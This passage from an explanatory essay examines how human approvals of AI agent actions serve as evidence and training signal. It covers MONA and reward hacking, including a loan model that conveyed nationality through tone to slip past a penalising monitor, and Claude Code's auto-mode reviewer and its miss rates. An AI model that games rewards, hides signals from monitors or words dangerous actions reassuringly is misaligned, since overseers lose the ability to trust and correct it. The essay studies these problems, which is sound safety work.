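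Planted prompts measure accuracy more directly, but one person's results are imprecise. If someone catches two of ten planted prompts, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. If one prompt in every 200 is planted, even that estimate would take 2,000 prompts. It is more practical to pool results from many people in similar conditions, such as everyone who has already answered 50 prompts that day.

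Planting tests in real work could also damage trust. Anthropic's testers were paid and knew they were being evaluated, but a programmer at work has not agreed to be tested. A programmer who sees a planted request to delete a database may stop trusting the agent, even though the agent never made the request. Announcing the tests avoids some of the deception, but people may then mistake a real dangerous request for a test and approve it, knowing that approving a test does nothing.

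A company could tell users in advance that tests occur, reveal each test as soon as they answer, and keep the results from their managers. It would also have to stop the agent from treating the planted command as part of the conversation. Even then, seeing dangerous prompts more often would probably make users more alert, so the measured accuracy would not reflect how they reviewed before the tests began.

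### Evidence that arrives later

What people do after a click can be more informative than the click. When someone edits a command before it runs, the developer gets both the agent's version and the one the person preferred, a pair that can be used for training on comparisons. Later, the developer can check whether anyone reversed the change, whether it passed code review and whether the work is still in use.

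The table follows one code change from an even prior. The approval rates are the ones used earlier, and the other rates are invented.

| Evidence | Rate if acceptable | Rate if unacceptable | Likelihood ratio | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User approves the change | 98% | 86.4% | 1.13 | 53% |
| Nobody reverses it for a week | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 72% |
| A colleague passes it in code review | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 86% |

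If someone had reversed the change within the week, the probability would have dropped from 53 to about 16 percent. These calculations assume that the pieces of evidence are independent, but a change may survive because the person who approved it without reading it has not opened the file since.

Waiting for this evidence slows learning and leaves the labels out of date. Cursor, which already rewards its Composer model partly for edits that stay in a project, releases a new version of the model about every five hours. After a week's wait, the feedback would be about a model more than 30 versions old.

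Labels can also be premature. Suppose users eventually reverse 20 percent of an agent's edits, half of them within a week. A developer who labels the edits after one week will count 90 percent as successes, though users will later reverse one in nine of those. Waiting longer makes the labels more accurate but less current.

Nobody can reverse a sent email, so the lack of a reversal is no evidence that sending it was acceptable. The final result of a long project is also weak evidence about any one action in it.

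### Approval as the training target

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to goal-directed agents, which choose actions for their expected results. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly a particular person, the overseer, would rate each action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A reflexive click is poor evidence of that considered judgement, so this definition excludes much of an approval log.

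Christiano expected such agents to fail gracefully. If an apathetic overseer rated actions superficially, he thought, the agent would work half-heartedly instead of pursuing a harmful goal, and people would soon notice unless the overseer had approved actions that hid the problem. That exception is serious for agents that learn from clicks. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users rewarded a chatbot for hiding the failure they needed to know about. A thorough search for highly rated actions is also likely to find some that the overseer rates highly by mistake.

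Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a version of the idea that needs very few human ratings. One learning system proposes each action, and 99 percent of the time the action runs without any challenge. In the other 1 percent, a second system can challenge the proposal, and a human operator scores only the challenged cases. Over 1,000 actions, the operator would typically see at most ten cases, and could use other, more cautious agents to help examine them.

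The proposing system learns only from scored cases, so in effect it chooses each action as if a score will follow. A tired reviewer can manage ten careful scores far more easily than a thousand prompts. The scheme collects training data but does little to prevent damage, since nearly every action runs before anyone looks at it. An agent that can delete files would still need permission rules or a reviewer.

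### How MONA rewards a single step

A team at Google DeepMind later built a training method on a similar principle, called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). MONA addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gains reward through a combination of steps that would not have earned it separately. For example, an agent might write trivial tests in one step and then pass them with bad code in the next.

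Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA replaces the later rewards with a judgement:

reward now + the overseer's approval of this step

The overseer looks ahead and rates how useful each step seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what the agent does next. The software then trains the agent on each step separately, using only that step's reward. If the agent writes trivial tests that make the next step easier, the extra reward from that next step no longer reinforces writing them. The agent can still learn to plan, but only in ways the overseer finds promising.

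In one experiment, a language model decided whether to accept synthetic loan applications. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. This answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time. They wanted the model to ignore nationality even though using it would earn more reward.

The model first wrote a summary of the application, and a second model penalised any reference to nationality. The first model then had to accept or reject the applicant from its summary alone, earning 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Without using nationality, the best possible average was

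0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

With MONA, the model scored roughly 0.4. With ordinary reinforcement learning it scored higher, which should have been impossible without using nationality, yet it received almost no penalties for mentioning nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

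The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through tone. Its summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 described the finances favourably. Its summary for an otherwise identical English applicant warned that the extremely low margin needed careful consideration. No sentence mentioned nationality, so a person approving the summaries one at a time would have had little reason to object.

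The penalty made little difference. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed it, rewarding references to nationality, and got much the same results. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on single steps helps, but weak evidence about how much the overseer's judgement contributed.

Using later evidence as a reward can bring back reward hacking. In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed model to the rewarded answer. A developer who rewards actions for how well the work holds up later could cause the same problem. Approval prompts avoid this particular problem because the person answers before the action runs.

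### MONA with a careless overseer

If an overseer approves everything by reflex, the approval adds the same amount to every action's reward. This doesn't change which action scores highest, so the agent learns only from its immediate reward. It gains no reason to set up a trick for later, but it also gets no guidance on which steps will help later.

The researchers tested a similar case in a simple grid game called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the round when it detects the box going in. The agent can earn extra reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Agents trained without any approval had to plan further ahead to learn the task at all, but they still avoided the trick better than agents whose approval contained a lot of random error.

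Real reviewers' approval varies with fatigue, and MONA could help somewhat with this. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, asking 50 harmless questions first would raise the chance of getting a dangerous command approved from about 83 to 95 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit the harmless questions with some of that gain and encourage the agent to ask more of them, while MONA would not. But MONA could still reward the agent for proposing the dangerous command when the reviewer was already tired.

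Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA also leaves the agent with a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. An agent can win approval in a single step by describing a dangerous command in reassuring terms, and MONA does nothing to discourage this. The method can also reduce performance, because an agent gets no credit for a good plan that the overseer doesn't appreciate. In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

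All of their Camera Dropbox overseers started from the correct answer, sometimes with errors added. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced them with a learned overseer made of two small models. One predicted whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted whether it belonged to the trick. The overseer used the difference between the two predictions as its approval.

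| Training | Used the trick | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With the learned overseer, the agent did neither in about 88 percent of cases. An agent that cannot complete the task has little chance to exploit it, so the zero offers little reassurance. The comparison is also uneven because the first two rows come from the original project's data, with training runs of about a million steps, while the best learned overseer's run lasted only 1,536 steps. Heath ran most settings once and cautions that longer training could improve the agent or bring the trick back.

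The learned overseer was trained on data that distinguished the trick from the intended behaviour. An approval log from careless reviewers would lack this distinction, because they would have approved many examples of both. MONA can limit what an agent gains from careless approvals over many steps, but someone still has to judge each step well for the agent to become useful.

### How auto mode reviews actions

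Another approach takes most of the decisions away from the tired person. Claude Code's auto mode allows some actions straight away, such as reading files and making ordinary edits inside the project, which people can inspect later through version control. It sends most riskier actions to a reviewing model, which checks whether they would destroy data, send private information elsewhere, weaken security or go beyond what the user asked for.

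Anthropic designed the reviewer to judge what a command would do, even if the command looks harmless. If the agent writes and runs a script, the reviewer considers the script's contents as well as the command that starts it. In the March 2026 design, the reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent could not persuade it to make a bad decision. It also did not see the output of commands, which protected it from instructions hidden in web pages or files but left it with less information about where the agent had found something.

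The review has two stages. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one reasons about the flagged actions.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases of overreach allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With both stages, the likelihood ratio for an allowed action is 0.996/0.17, or about 5.9, which would raise an even prior to 85 percent. An approval from Anthropic's testers would raise the same prior to 53 percent. The comparison is rough because the reviewer's figures rest on only 52 cases of overreach, which differ from the planted commands. The reviewer is also likely to repeat its mistakes, so ten allowances of the same action may provide little more evidence than one.

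When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4 percent, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to produce 20 of them. A return to manual approval therefore usually means that there is a real conflict or that the reviewer is repeating a mistake because it lacks information. The user's answer is especially useful then, though a user who has been away for hours may need time to work out what the agent was doing.

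Auto mode ignores broad allow rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer. The narrow rules it keeps can still let through a command with an unexpected argument. An optional setting sends nearly all shell commands to the reviewer, regardless of the user's allow rules.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a research preview of auto mode for Team customers on March 24, and the feature became available to all Claude Code users on July 10. On August 14 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for people who had pinned another default. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most other Claude apps on those plans. Current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default on every plan in the terminal and Visual Studio Code, with exceptions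 such as organisations that use its configuration for US health-privacy law.

### What people gain and lose with automatic review

The case for automatic review is strongest for people who would otherwise approve by reflex. The automatic reviewer blocked 89 percent of the planted commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent. Developers can also repair and retest the reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and Anthropic then gave it more information about the code and data it was protecting. Its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

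In return, the vendor decides much of what counts as dangerous. Users and companies can change the rules, describe trusted systems in ordinary language, and require a human decision on chosen actions such as publishing code. But many will probably keep the defaults, as most website visitors did with cookie notices, and Anthropic can change those defaults in an update. Under the default rules, the reviewer blocks the agent from sending secrets outside the organisation even when the user explicitly requests it. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

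A fixed prohibition protects a user who would approve anything, but it can frustrate one who has a good reason to allow the action. Some experienced users therefore leave some actions to auto mode and review others themselves. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode to check every action on production infrastructure by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, returns to manual review before Claude comments on colleagues' code. The vendor chose these customers, but the arrangement makes sense because a person who asks to review a particular kind of action is more likely to read the prompt.

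Automatic review also leaves fewer human decisions to learn from. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Most of the lost answers would have been weak evidence, but some would have been refusals, which are more informative. People may also review less code, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced in November that Claude can approve proposed code changes when a team's policy allows it. Training a new reviewer only on an old reviewer's decisions would carry over the mistakes that neither detects.

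A developer can keep some human judgement by sending a sample of allowed actions to rested reviewers. Suppose five in 1,000 actions are unacceptable and a company checks 50 allowed actions a day, spending about half a minute on each. At the March error rates, a random sample would contain an unacceptable action only about once every 23 days. If the company sampled only actions that the quick check had flagged and the slower one had then allowed, it would find one about every three days. It would still need to sample some actions at random, because the quick check misses some dangerous ones.
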